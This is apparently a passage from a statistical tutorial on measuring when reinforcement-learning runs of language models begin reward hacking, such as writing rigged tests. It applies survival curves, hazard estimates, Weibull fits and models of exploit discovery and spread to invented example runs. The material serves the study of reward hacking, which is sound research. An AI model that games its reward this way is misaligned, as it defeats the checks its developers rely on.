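Ten runs per recipe can be too few to compare two recipes. Fay and colleagues combine the beta product intervals for two groups in a way that matches Fisher's exact test when there is no censoring before the chosen step. If five of ten runs hack under one recipe and one of ten under another, the two-sided p-value is 0.14, which is weak evidence of a difference even though hacking was five times as common under the first recipe. Fay and colleagues also describe earlier simulations with groups of 50 and 100 and no true difference. In these, the log-log method could give a false positive in favour of one particular group almost 10% of the time, against a target of 2.5%.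 The beta product method did so less than 1% of the time, so it rarely finds a false difference but can miss real ones.

Each of these intervals applies to one step chosen in advance. If intervals are drawn at every step, the shaded area they form often doesn't contain the whole true curve. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* tested this with 1,000 simulated data sets of 200 subjects each. The 95% intervals contained the entire true curve over the range studied in only 38.8% of the data sets. A claim about the shape of the whole curve needs a simultaneous confidence band, which is wider.

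### Three averages

Researchers often want a single number for how long a training recipe runs before hacking begins. The ten runs give three different averages, depending on how the analyst treats the five runs without an onset.

Averaging only the runs that hacked gives (60 + 90 + 90 + 130 + 210)/5 = 116 steps, but this leaves out the runs that lasted longest.

If we count each run that hadn't begun to hack as starting at its last observed step, the average is 233. This is also too low, and we can't tell from the data by how much. If the four runs that reached step 400 had all gone on to begin hacking at step 10,000, the average would be 4,073.

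The third option is the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve up to a chosen step, called the restricted mean. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies the height of each flat stretch by its length:

60 × 1 + 30 × 0.90 + 40 × 0.70 + 80 × 0.60 + 190 × 0.48 = 254 steps.

The restricted mean estimates how many of the first 400 steps an average run completes before hacking begins. It doesn't depend on what happens after step 400, so the unknown late onsets don't affect it. Its standard error, from a formula similar to Greenwood's, is about 47 steps.

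*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses the restricted mean to measure how long language-model agents hold out for a larger reward instead of eating a marshmallow. The event is the first minute in which an agent announces that it is eating. Agents that never do so are censored at the end, and the restricted mean is the agents' average waiting time up to that point.

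A restricted mean can be interpreted only if its end step is given, and a comparison between recipes has to use the same end step for both. Two recipes can also have the same restricted mean when their runs behave very differently. If half the runs of one recipe start hacking at step 100 and the rest never do, the restricted mean to step 400 is 250, the same as for a recipe whose runs all start hacking at step 250. Reporting S(400) as well would reveal the difference, since it is 0.5 for the first recipe and 0 for the second.

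The median depends only on the order of the runs, so recording unhacked runs as onsets at their last step does not change the median if it comes before any censoring. In the ten runs, the crash at step 150 comes before the median at step 210. Recording the crash as an onset would make it the fifth of ten, and the curve would reach 0.5 at step 150, 60 steps too early.

### When evaluations are far apart

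The calculations so far date each onset to the evaluation that detected it, although the true onset could be up to nine steps earlier. With evaluations every 10 steps, this hardly matters. If every onset came as early as its interval allows, the restricted mean would fall only from 254 to about 249.

With evaluations every 100 steps, the same runs would give Ŝ = 0.70 at step 100, 0.58 at step 200 and 0.47 at step 300. The curve is a reasonable estimate at those three steps but not along the flat lines between them. The restricted mean could be anywhere from about 222 to 275, depending on where the onsets fell between evaluations.

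In 1976, the statistician Bruce Turnbull published an estimator that works with the intervals directly. It proceeds as follows:

1. List the candidate intervals, the shortest stretches of training in which the data allow an onset to be placed. For the ten runs, these are steps 51–60, 81–90, 121–130 and 201–210, plus everything after step 400.
2. Give each candidate an equal share of the total probability.
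3. Divide each run among the candidates that fit its record, in proportion to their current shares. Run A fits only steps 51–60. Run E, last seen clean at step 150, fits both steps 201–210 and the stretch after step 400.
4. Average over the runs to get new shares, and repeat until the shares stop changing.

The first round splits run E evenly, so steps 201–210 receive a share of 0.15. The next rounds give 0.125 and 0.121, and the share settles at 0.12, which matches the drop in the Kaplan–Meier curve. The other shares match too. When the onset intervals don't overlap, the two methods give the same heights at the evaluation steps, but Turnbull's curve doesn't specify where within each interval the drop occurs.

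Turnbull's method is needed when the intervals overlap, because runs had different evaluation schedules or some evaluations are missing. Suppose the evaluations of run B between steps 50 and 130 were lost. Its onset could then lie in any of the first three intervals. Dating the onset to step 130, when the remaining records first show the run hacking, would give S(90) = 0.80. Turnbull's estimator divides run B equally among the three intervals and gives 0.73, which is closer to the 0.70 from the complete records. Greenwood's formula doesn't apply to this curve, so researchers usually estimate its uncertainty by resampling the runs.

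Turnbull's method is unsuitable for intervals that come from trying several onset rules, such as the twelve threshold pairs in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each pair defines a slightly different event, so there is no single hidden onset to estimate. It is better to calculate one survival curve for each pair and plot the curves together.

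### Runs that share a starting checkpoint

Greenwood's formula and the beta product procedure both assume that the runs are independent. Whether they are depends on the question. Ten runs with different seeds from one saved model, or checkpoint, are independent evidence about training from that checkpoint, but much weaker evidence about a wider recipe that includes producing the checkpoint.

If fine-tuning happens to produce a checkpoint that writes rigged tests unusually often, all ten runs inherit this tendency and may hack early. Another fine-tuning run with the same settings might have produced a checkpoint from which most runs never hack. The ten seeds can't reveal this variation because they all start from the same checkpoint.

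The variance of a simple proportion gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost. If each checkpoint has m runs whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, this variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent runs. With four checkpoints, five runs from each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 20 runs give about as much information as seven independent ones.

The standard remedy is to resample whole checkpoints, a method called the cluster bootstrap. With eight checkpoints, the analyst draws eight at random, allowing repeats, and includes every run from each checkpoint drawn. If a checkpoint comes up twice, its runs count twice. The analyst then recalculates the Kaplan–Meier curve and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The 95% confidence interval for S(400) covers the middle 95% of the resulting values. When two recipes start from the same checkpoints,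 each resample should use the same draw for both, so that the comparison is still between runs with a common origin.

Resampling individual runs rather than whole checkpoints would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow. But resampling by checkpoint can't make up for having too few checkpoints. Suppose runs A to E came from one checkpoint and runs F to J from another. The first group's curve falls to 0.20 by step 130 and ends with the crash at step 150. The second group's curve is 0.80 at step 400.

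Only three resamples are possible: the first checkpoint twice, the second twice, or one of each. Their values for S(400) are undefined, 0.80 and 0.48, respectively. Plotting the two checkpoints separately and saying that they differ would be more informative. For a fixed number of runs, more checkpoints with fewer seeds each give a better estimate for the wider recipe, although each new checkpoint adds to the cost.

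### Reading and reporting a curve

A Kaplan–Meier plot is a staircase that drops at each onset. Large drops late in the curve are easy to misread because the size of a drop depends on how many runs are still at risk. A single onset lowers the ten-run curve by 0.10 at step 60, but the same onset would halve the estimate if only two runs were left at risk.

For this reason, a plot should show the number of runs at risk below the horizontal axis. For the ten runs, it would be:

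| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs at risk | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Tick marks on the curve show where runs were censored. Here there would be one at step 150 and another, representing four runs, at step 400. Without the first mark, a reader couldn't tell that a run had dropped out between steps 130 and 210. The caption should give the reason for each loss, the onset rule, the evaluation schedule, the number of starting checkpoints and the method used to calculate the interval. Roskes notes that medical papers often show these curves without error bands. With ten runs, leaving them out would hide that S(400) could plausibly be 0.2 or 0.7.

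The curve should stop at the last observed step, but software still has to return a value when a user asks for a later step. *Beta Product Confidence Procedure for Right Censored Data* (Fay, 2022) describes an R package that can keep the last value, drop to zero or use half the last value. For step 500 of the ten-run recipe, these conventions would give 0.48, 0 and 0.24, although none of the runs trained beyond step 400.

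## Estimating the hazard over training

The Kaplan–Meier curve for the ten invented runs falls from 1 to 0.48, but it doesn't directly show whether a clean run was more likely to begin reward hacking at step 80 or at step 300. Comparing those risks requires estimating the hazard, which is much harder than estimating the curve.

NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, an engineering handbook, compares the hazard to a car's speedometer reading. By that analogy, the survival curve is like a record of the distance covered, and it is hard to work out a speed from a few recorded positions. Every onset before step 200 affects the estimate of S(200), but the hazard at step 200 depends on how many runs begin to hack near that step, and only one of the ten did.

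The d/r values behind the Kaplan–Meier curve are 0.10 at step 60, 0.22 at step 90, 0.14 at step 130, 0.20 at step 210, and zero at the other 396 steps. They work well for drawing the curve, but as hazard estimates they imply that a clean run had a 20% chance of starting to hack at step 210 and no chance at step 209, which is implausible. A usable estimate has to pool neighbouring steps. Pooling more steps makes the estimate less noisy but can hide real changes in the hazard.

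Adding runs also improves the hazard estimate more slowly than it improves the survival curve. The error of a survival estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. For the smoothed hazard estimate in *Smooth and non-smooth estimates of a monotone hazard* (2011), the error is inversely proportional to the number of runs to the power 2/5, so halving it takes 5.7 times as many.

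### The Nelson–Aalen estimate

One way to avoid the spikes is to add them up. The Nelson–Aalen estimator, which Wayne Nelson and Odd Aalen developed in the 1960s and 1970s, estimates the cumulative hazard:

Ĥ(t) = the sum of d/r over all onset steps up to t.

For the ten runs, the estimated cumulative hazard rises to 0.10 at step 60, 0.32 at step 90, 0.47 at step 130 and 0.67 at step 210, then stays level to step 400. Converting the final value to a survival probability gives e^(−0.67), or 0.51, compared with the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 0.48. The two differ because e^(−h) is close to 1 − h only when the hazard h at a step is small, and an estimated hazard of one in five is too large.

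The slope of the curve is the hazard, so its bends show how the hazard changes:

- A straight line means a constant hazard.
- A curve that gets steeper means a rising hazard.
- A curve that flattens means a falling one.

For the recipe with no risk for 50 steps, a hazard of 0.02 per step for the next 50 and 0.002 after that, the true cumulative hazard is zero until step 50, rises to 1.0 by step 100 and gains only another 0.4 by step 300. The bends at steps 50 and 100 would be easy to see with a few hundred runs.

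With ten runs, the bends in the curve are much less reliable. The estimated curve seems to flatten, rising by 0.32 in the first 100 steps, 0.14 in the next 100 and 0.20 in the last 200, but the last rise comes entirely from run F, whose onset adds 0.20 because only five runs were still at risk. The flat stretch after step 210 is also weak evidence of safety. If the hazard were constant at 0.0021 per step, four runs would all get through those 190 steps without starting to reward hack about one time in five.

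### Constant hazards within windows

Another approach is to divide training into windows and assume that the hazard is constant within each one. The calculation that gave d/r for a single step then works for a whole window if we replace runs with run-steps, the total number of steps that runs spent at risk in that window. If a window contains D onsets in E run-steps, the most likely hazard is D/E. *L0 regularisation for the estimation of piecewise constant hazard rates* (2016) reaches the same estimate in continuous time, where a window with hazard h contributes D log h − hE to the log-likelihood.

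Suppose the windows end at steps 100, 200 and 400. In the first window, run A contributes 60 run-steps, runs B and C contribute 90 each, and the other seven contribute 100 each, for a total of 940. The crashed run E adds 50 run-steps to the second window and none to the third.

| Steps | Onsets | Run-steps | Hazard per step | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 3 | 940 | 0.0032 | 0.0007 to 0.0093 |
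| 101–200 | 1 | 580 | 0.0017 | 0.00004 to 0.0096 |
| 201–400 | 1 | 810 | 0.0012 | 0.00003 to 0.0069 |
| All | 5 | 2,330 | 0.0021 | 0.0007 to 0.0050 |

The intervals are based on a Poisson model of the number of onsets, which is standard for rare events. An observed count of five is compatible with an expected count between 1.62 and 11.67, and dividing these limits by 2,330 gives the interval in the last row. The relative error of a rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of onsets, so it is 45% for five onsets and 100% for one, however many run-steps the window contains.

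The estimated hazard falls by more than half from the first window to the last, which looks like a real change. A likelihood-ratio test can check this by comparing how well the three rates explain the data with how well a single rate does. The test statistic is

2 × the sum of D × log(window rate / overall rate) = 0.84.

If the hazard were constant, the statistic would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.66. The approximation is rough with only five onsets, but a direct calculation shows that if five onsets fell at random among the 2,330 run-steps, three or more would land in the first window about a third of the time. The ten runs therefore provide almost no evidence that the hazard fell. They don't show that it was constant either, since the intervals also allow a large fall or a large rise.

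The result depends heavily on where the windows begin and end. Suppose an analyst notices that all the early onsets came after step 50 and chooses windows of 1–50, 51–100 and 101–400. The hazards become 0, 0.0068 and 0.0014, which look like a burst of hacking after a quiet start, and the p-value drops to 0.07. That p-value is misleading because the analyst chose the windows to fit the pattern. It is safer to set the boundaries before looking at the onsets, for example at the step where the learning rate stops rising or a new set of problems begins. They should also fall on evaluation steps, so that each onset clearly belongs to one window.

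*A Change-Point Model for Detecting Heterogeneity in Ordered Survival Responses* (2016) describes choosing the number of windows as a balance between bias and variance. Too few windows hide changes, and too many leave little data for estimating each rate. When many records are censored, *A Flexible Partially Linear Single Index Proportional Hazards Regression Model* (2025) recommends using the Kaplan–Meier curve to choose windows so that survival probability falls by about the same amount in each. For the ten runs, a single cut at step 100 roughly achieves this, with the curve dropping by 0.30 before the cut and 0.22 after it. This gives rates of 0.0032 and 0.0014, with a p-value of 0.38.

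### Smoothing

A real hazard probably doesn't jump at step 100, so many analysts prefer a smooth curve. *Gone with the Record* describes the usual method, which spreads each jump of the Nelson–Aalen curve over the steps around it. In the formula that *Gone with the Record* (2022) gives, the estimate is

ĥ(t) = (1/b) × the sum of K((t − s)/b) × d/r over onset steps s.

Here K is a weighting function called a kernel, and b is the bandwidth, the distance from t within which onsets count. The simplest kernel gives equal weight to every onset within b steps of t. With this kernel, the estimate is the rise of the Nelson–Aalen curve from t − b to t + b, divided by 2b.

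The table shows this estimate for the ten runs with two bandwidths.

| Step | Bandwidth of 50 steps | Bandwidth of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0047 | 0.0023 |
| 200 | 0.0020 | 0.0017 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.0010 |

The estimated risk peaks near step 100 and disappears by step 300 with the narrow bandwidth but declines gently with the wide one, although both columns come from the same five onsets. *A New Look at the Visual Performance of Nonparametric Hazard Rate Estimators* (2026) describes more smoothing as reducing noise at the expense of some oversimplification. With so few onsets, a smooth curve mostly reflects the bandwidth, so a plot should show at least two bandwidths and mark the onsets along the axis.

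Smoothing also causes errors at the edges. If the true hazard is constant at 0.002 and the bandwidth is 50, half of the smoothing window at step 0 lies before training began. The estimate there averages 0.001 and climbs to 0.002 by step 50, and a reader could mistake this rise for models gradually becoming more likely to hack. *Nonparametric hazard rate estimation with associated kernels and minimax bandwidth choice* (2025) stresses the need for an estimator without this bias when the hazard isn't zero at the start. Special kernels can correct the problem near step 0.

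The hazard estimate is harder to fix at the end of training. *Smooth estimation of a monotone hazard and a monotone density* (2015) finds that boundary kernels improve the curve but can't make it reliable at the last observed step. *Piecewise Constant Hazard Estimation with the Fused Lasso* (2024) limits its estimates to the part of the time range with enough data, because records become sparse near the ends. The same restriction makes sense for training runs, especially when only four or five remain at risk.

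### The Weibull model

Windows and smoothing allow the hazard to take almost any shape. The Weibull model assumes much more and needs only two numbers, a scale λ and a shape k. Its survival function and hazard are

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k) and h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k − 1).

The hazard is constant when the shape parameter k is 1, rises over training when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. Each time the step number doubles, the hazard doubles if k is 2 and falls by 29% if k is 0.5. Because k alone determines whether the hazard rises or falls, the model is useful when different ways of finding an exploit would make the hazard move in different directions.

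*Minimum message length inference of the Weibull distribution* (Makalic and Schmidt, 2022) gives the equation for the most likely shape when some records are censored. For the ten runs, the estimated shape is 1.01, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.47 to 2.2. Each time the step number doubles, the hazard falls by almost a third if the shape is at the lower limit and more than doubles if it is at the upper limit.

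A Weibull shape of 1.01 means the fitted hazard is almost constant, although the three windows appeared to show a fall. A Weibull hazard must rise throughout training, fall throughout or stay constant. The absence of onsets in the first 50 steps raises the estimated shape, the long period without onsets after step 210 lowers it, and these effects nearly cancel. A recipe whose hazard rises and later falls can therefore produce a shape near 1, so researchers should compare the fitted curve with the Nelson–Aalen estimate before interpreting the shape.

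The maximum likelihood estimate of the Weibull shape also tends to be too high in small samples. Truong, Mphekgwana and Pal (2025), in *A revisit to maximum likelihood estimation of Weibull model parameters*, give the average excess without censoring as about 1.38 times the true shape, divided by the number of observations. In Makalic and Schmidt's simulations with ten observations and a true shape of 1, which means a constant hazard, the average estimate was 1.17. A training recipe with a constant hazard will therefore often appear to have a rising one.

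Makalic and Schmidt also describe Yang and Xie's correction for censored data, which changes one term in the equation and lowers the estimate for the ten runs from 1.01 to 0.86. Both values are well inside the interval, but an analyst who reported only the direction would call the hazard slightly rising without the correction and falling with it.

### How many onsets a shape needs

The precision of the shape depends mainly on the number of onsets. When every run hacks before training ends, the standard error of log k is about

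0.78 / √(number of onsets).

The constant is √6/π, which follows from the formula for the Fisher information that Makalic and Schmidt use. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true shape of 1.5, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The difference between log 1.5 and log 1 must then be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. This requires

(2.80 × 0.78 / log 1.5)² ≈ 29 onsets,

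or about 30 in round numbers.

Censoring raises the requirement because it hides the latest onsets, which help show how widely onset times spread. If half the runs are still clean at a fixed final step, the constant rises from 0.78 to about 0.93. The table gives approximate numbers for three true shapes.

| True shape | Onsets needed, no censoring | Onsets needed, half the runs censored | Runs needed, half censored |
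|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 144 | 203 | 405 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 41 | 82 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 28 |

A falling hazard needs as many onsets as the rising hazard with the inverse shape, so a shape of 0.67 needs as many as a shape of 1.5. These figures come from a large-sample formula and are too low for the smallest entries, where the bias matters most.

Most experiments are far smaller. Deng and colleagues trained ten runs for each of their main recipes, enough to detect, at best, a shape as extreme as 2 in a single recipe. Each run of their larger model used about 49 GPU-hours on average. At that rate, the 82 runs needed to detect a shape of 1.5 with half of them censored would take about 4,000 GPU-hours, almost half the compute used for their entire data set of 325 runs.

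Pooling recipes reduces the number of runs needed per recipe. An analyst can give each recipe its own scale but assume that all of them share one shape, so that eight recipes with ten runs each provide up to 80 onsets for estimating that shape. This is a substantial assumption, because a change of recipe that alters how models find the exploit may change the shape as well as the typical onset step.

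### More seeds or longer runs

With a fixed computing budget, researchers can train more seeds or train each one for longer. If the hazard is constant, this choice doesn't affect the precision of the estimated rate. Samaniego and Chong (1999) explain in *On the Performance of Weibull Life Tests*, a paper on testing equipment, that under this assumption only the number of failures and the total time on test matter. Testing more units just makes the test finish sooner.

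For example, at a hazard of 0.0021, collecting 30 onsets takes about 14,000 run-steps. Researchers would need about 86 runs of 200 steps, 52 runs of 400 or 37 runs of 800. If every run stops at its onset, the total training is the same in all three cases.

If the hazard changes, however, many short runs can mislead badly. Samaniego and Chong discuss a test that assumes a constant hazard and is meant to distinguish equipment with a mean life of 1,000 hours from equipment with a mean life of 500. The test runs 28 units and stops at the 14th failure. It should pass the poorer equipment only 10% of the time. But if lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution, it passes that equipment 98.5% of the time with a shape of 3, and 46% of the time even with a shape of 1.5. When the hazard rises, few units fail early, so the test accumulates many hours without failures and the equipment looks durable.

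The same mistake is possible in training. If hacking is rare before step 200 and common afterwards, 100 runs that end at step 100 without hacking provide 10,000 run-steps of data but no information about the hazard after step 200.

Adding seeds helps most with questions about steps that the existing runs already cover. Each new run adds to the number at risk at the early steps and provides more evidence about differences between runs. Questions about later steps require longer runs, because 400-step runs provide no data on the hazard at step 600, however many there are. Longer runs also reduce censoring, which makes each onset more informative about the Weibull shape.

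Extending the four clean runs to step 800 would take at most 1,600 training steps, about the same as six new 400-step runs that stop at onset. But the extension may not continue the original recipe. Deng and colleagues, for example, use a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over a run. If such a schedule ends at zero, the learning rate at step 300 is about 15% of its peak in a 400-step run and 69% in an 800-step run, ignoring the brief rise at the start. An 800-step run therefore differs from a 400-step run even during the first 400 steps, and extending a 400-step run past the end of its schedule requires choosing a new learning rate. A constant learning rate avoids this problem.

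### Predicting beyond the last step

Researchers may still want to predict what would happen in a longer run without doing one. Chen notes that estimating a survival time beyond the data requires a way to extrapolate, such as a parametric model. Three simple assumptions give very different predictions for the ten-run recipe at step 800.

| Assumption | S(800) | Runs out of 100 that would have begun to hack |
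|---|---|---|
| The hazard is 0.0021 throughout | 0.18 | 82 |
| The curve stands at 0.48 at step 400, then the last window's hazard of 0.0012 continues | 0.29 | 71 |
| No run begins to hack after step 400 | 0.48 | 52 |

The ten records are consistent with each of these assumptions. The fitted Weibull curve also gives about 0.18, but this adds little independent support because a Weibull model with a shape parameter near 1 is almost the same as a constant-hazard model.

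The gap between 0.18 and 0.48 comes only from the choice of assumption. Each estimated rate is also uncertain. Even if the hazard is constant, its 95% interval of 0.0007 to 0.0050 puts survival at step 800 anywhere between 0.57 and 0.02. A prediction for step 800 should therefore state its assumption and show at least one alternative. If the decision depends on which assumption is right, a few longer runs will help more than a better fit to the first 400 steps.

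### When no run hacks

If none of the runs hack, the estimated hazard is zero, but the true hazard may not be. Suppose ten runs all reach step 400 without hacking, for a total of 4,000 run-steps. With a constant hazard h, the probability of this result is about e^(−4,000h). It falls to 5% when 4,000h is about 3, so the 95% upper bound is

3 / run-steps = 3/4,000 = 0.00075 per step.

Doctors use a similar rule for complications that have not yet occurred. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit it to Hanley and give the maximum risk as 3/n after n patients without a complication, if n is above 30. Engineers count total test time instead of patients. In an example on ReliaWiki's *1P-Exponential Data Analysis with No Failures*, 70 fans run for 200 hours each without a failure. The rule gives a 95% upper bound on the failure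 rate of 3/14,000 per hour, or about one failure every 4,700 hours.

The upper bound from the ten clean runs, 0.00075, is still high enough that about 26% of runs would hack within 400 steps. Showing that the hazard is below 0.0001 would take 30,000 clean run-steps, or 75 runs of 400 steps. The bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval, like the ones for the windows, would use 3.7 instead of 3.

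According to NASA (2023) slides on testing electronics, such calculations usually assume a constant failure rate, and the result is an upper bound if the rate is actually falling. If the hazard rises during training, a bound from early steps does not limit the hazard at later ones. The formula would give 0.00075 even if the 4,000 clean run-steps came from 100 runs of 40 steps each.

The same rule can be applied to stretches within a data set that have no onsets. In the original ten runs, no onset occurred during the first 50 steps, or 500 run-steps, so the upper bound on the hazard there is 0.006, almost three times the average over all of training. After step 210, four runs continued for a combined 760 run-steps without an onset, which gives a bound of 0.0039. This is above the 0.0032 estimated for the first 100 steps, so it doesn't establish that the hazard had fallen.

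## How ways of finding an exploit shape the hazard

The ten invented runs are compatible with a rising, constant or falling hazard. A theory of how models find exploits can narrow these options, because different ways of finding one give the hazard different shapes.

The routes also differ in how much the onset step varies between seeds. A useful measure of this is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the onset step divided by its mean. It can be calculated directly only when nearly every run hacks, because leaving out late onsets makes it too small.

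### Blind search

The simplest assumption is that training doesn't change how often the model tries the exploit, and that one rewarded exploit is enough to start hacking. Suppose each step has N responses and each response is a rewarded exploit with probability p. The chance that a step contains no exploit is (1 − p)^N, so

h = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With N = 256 and p = 0.00001, the hazard is 0.00256 per step. This is almost exactly Np, the expected number of rewarded exploit responses per step. When researchers measure this expected number before training, they call it the exposure.

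The hazard is the same at every step. A quarter of runs begin to hack by step 113, half by about step 271, and three quarters by step 541. The mean is 391 steps, and the standard deviation is almost equal to the mean.

Blind search is also memoryless. A run that is clean at step 271 has an even chance of staying clean for another 271 steps, the same chance it had at the start. A long clean record is therefore no evidence that a run is safer than a new one.

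The formula assumes that exploits are scattered independently over the responses, but they may cluster on a few problems. Suppose only one problem in 50,000 allows the exploit, but half of the responses to that problem use it. The average rate is still 0.00001 per response. If each step has 16 new problems with 16 responses to each, a step that includes such a problem will almost always produce an exploit, so the hazard is about 16/50,000, or 0.00032. The median wait becomes about 2,200 steps, eight times the wait calculated from the average rate. Exposure measurements should therefore record which problems produced exploits as well as the number of exploits.

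### When hacking takes many rewarded exploits

A single reward may change the model too little to matter. Suppose instead that hacking begins at the k-th rewarded exploit, and that these hits arrive at a constant average rate of λ = Np per step. A run is clean at step t if it has had fewer than k hits. For rare hits, the probability of this is close to

S(t) = e^(−λt) × (1 + λt + (λt)²/2 + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

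This is the survival function of a gamma distribution. The total wait is the sum of k independent waits, each with mean and standard deviation 1/λ, so its mean is k/λ and its standard deviation is √k/λ. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is therefore 1/√k.

The hazard follows from a simple observation. A clean run can begin to hack at the next hit only if it has already had k − 1 hits. Hence

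h(t) ≈ λ × P(k − 1 hits so far, given fewer than k).

If reward hacking begins only after several hits, the hazard is close to zero early in training because hardly any runs are one hit away. Later, most runs that are still clean need only one more hit, so the hazard approaches λ, the rate at which hits arrive.

The table compares requiring one hit with requiring ten. When ten are required, p is set ten times higher, at 0.0001, so that the mean onset is 391 steps in both cases.

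| Step | Hazard, one hit | Runs still clean | Hazard, ten hits | Runs still clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0026 | 77% | 0.00003 | 99.97% |
| 200 | 0.0026 | 60% | 0.0011 | 96% |
| 400 | 0.0026 | 36% | 0.0073 | 43% |
| 800 | 0.0026 | 13% | 0.015 | 0.4% |

With ten hits, the relative spread falls from 1 to 0.32. The hazard would eventually level off at 0.0256, but it is still well below that at step 800, when only one run in 250 has not started reward hacking. Researchers would therefore see only the rise. A Weibull model fitted to these onsets would have a shape of around 3.5, far enough from 1 to detect with ten uncensored runs.

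Lyu and colleagues counted at least 234 rewarded exploit responses by each onset. If onset required that many independent responses occurring at a constant rate, the relative spread of onset times would be only 6.5%. But this calculation leaves out reinforcement, which makes each rewarded exploit more likely to happen again.

### Growth after discovery

To include reinforcement, we need to know how an update changes the share of responses that use the exploit. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such changes are described by the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to track the average value of a trait, such as tail length, from one generation to the next. In training, the population is the set of possible responses, and an update changes each one's probability.

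Let ω be a response's probability after the update divided by its probability before, and let s be its score for the trait. The average score then changes by

Cov(ω, s) + the average of ω × (change in s).

The covariance measures selection, which raises the average if high-scoring responses become more probable. The other term covers changes in the scores themselves. It is zero for any trait that can be read from the text alone, such as whether a response contains a rigged test function, because the score doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote the response.

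For an exploit, s is 1 if the response uses it and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the exploit's share x. If the update multiplies the probability of exploit responses by ω₁ on average, and that of all other responses by ω₀, the Price equation reduces to

change in x = x(1 − x)(ω₁ − ω₀).

The share barely changes when the exploit is very rare, because there is almost nothing to reinforce, or when it is nearly universal. An equivalent form is easier to use. Each update multiplies the odds x/(1 − x) by ω₁/ω₀. If this ratio stays constant and we write it as e^g, then after t steps from a starting share x₀,

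x(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − x₀)/x₀) × e^(−gt)).

This is logistic growth, an S-shaped curve. At a rate of g = 0.2, the odds of the exploit grow by 22% per step. An exploit that starts in 1 of 256 responses reaches about 3% of responses after 10 steps, 18% after 20 and 50% after about 28 (ln(255)/0.2).

If blind search finds the exploit and growth then always takes 28 steps, the hazard is zero for the first 28 steps and 0.00256 afterwards. This delay moves the median onset from step 271 to step 299 but reduces the relative spread only from 1 to 0.93. The length of the delay depends on the onset rule, because the share passes 5% about 15 steps before it reaches one half at this growth rate, and 59 steps before at a rate of 0.05.

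Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from a supposed user, and only correct answers earned reward. In separate conditions, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. The researchers trained three seeds per condition for 100 updates and measured how much wrong hints changed the model's answers. In every condition, the equation's final estimates differed from the measured changes by less than 0.016 on average.

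Results in that experiment also varied across seeds. The model ended up following almost every wrong hint in one of three runs when hints were right half the time, in two of three at 75%, and in two of three at 90%. Following a usually reliable hint isn't strictly reward hacking, because the reward had no flaw, but the experiment shows that a shortcut can spread in some runs of a training recipe and not in others.

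The Price equation accounts for changes but, as Soubki and colleagues stress, does not forecast them, because it needs the values of ω, which are known only after each update. Logistic growth adds the assumption that ω₁/ω₀ stays constant. Mann, in *The Price Equation Since Price*, derives a version of the equation for categories, which would suit a run with several exploits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) extends the accounting with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

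The assumption of a constant growth rate is questionable while an exploit is rare. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the policy is a short list of actions with adjustable scores. The update to an action's score is proportional to the action's advantage and to the probability of sampling it, so a rare exploit grows more slowly than a common one.

The update rule can greatly change how long an exploit takes to spread. Suppose a model has only two actions, an exploit that earns reward and an alternative that doesn't, and the learning rate is set so that the exploit's log-odds grow by 0.2 per step when its share is one half. Under Geodesic's rule, the share takes about 333 steps to grow from 1 in 256 to one half, compared with 28 if the log-odds grew by 0.2 at every step. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, strengthens the updates for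 rare successes and cuts the time to about 80 steps if the groups are large. Neither figure predicts real training, because a language model shares its weights across all prompts. The growth rate has to be measured, for example by planting a hack and tracking its share.

### Between one hit and many

The 28-step figure also assumes that the first rewarded exploit raises the model's probability of using it about 390-fold in a single update, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 256. If the increase is smaller, training has to continue until the exploit is rewarded a second time, and then a third.

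Suppose each hit multiplies p by m. The average wait for the first hit is 391 steps, for the second 391/m, for the third 391/m², and so on. Adding up the means and variances of these waits gives a relative spread of

√((m − 1)/(m + 1)).

| Effect of each hit on p | Mean total wait | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|
| multiplies it by 10 | 434 steps | 0.90 |
| doubles it | 782 steps | 0.58 |
| raises it by half | 1,173 steps | 0.45 |

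With strong reinforcement, the wait for the first rewarded exploit takes up most of the time before onset, so onset steps are distributed almost as they would be under blind search, however many rewarded exploits have accumulated by then. When reinforcement is weak, the time to onset consists of several waits of similar length, and their random variation tends to average out. Onset steps can therefore vary widely even if runs have several hundred rewarded exploits by onset, as long as most of those exploits came in a late burst. Researchers could check this by logging the step of every rewarded exploit.

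### How an early exploit can disappear

An exploit can disappear soon after it is discovered because, while it is rare, its growth depends on whether the next few batches happen to contain it. The logistic curve omits this possibility because it always rises.

A model from population genetics can roughly estimate how often a discovered exploit spreads. Suppose one exploit in a batch leads to an average of 1.22 in the next, which matches a growth rate of 0.2, and that the actual number follows a Poisson distribution. There is then a 29% chance that the next batch contains none. If the exploit is lost whenever a batch contains none, about 66% of discoveries eventually die out and 34% spread. Counting only discoveries that spread lowers the hazard from 0.00256 to 0.00087, though it remains constant over training. The median time to the first such discovery is about 800 steps, compared with 271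 for the first discovery of any kind.

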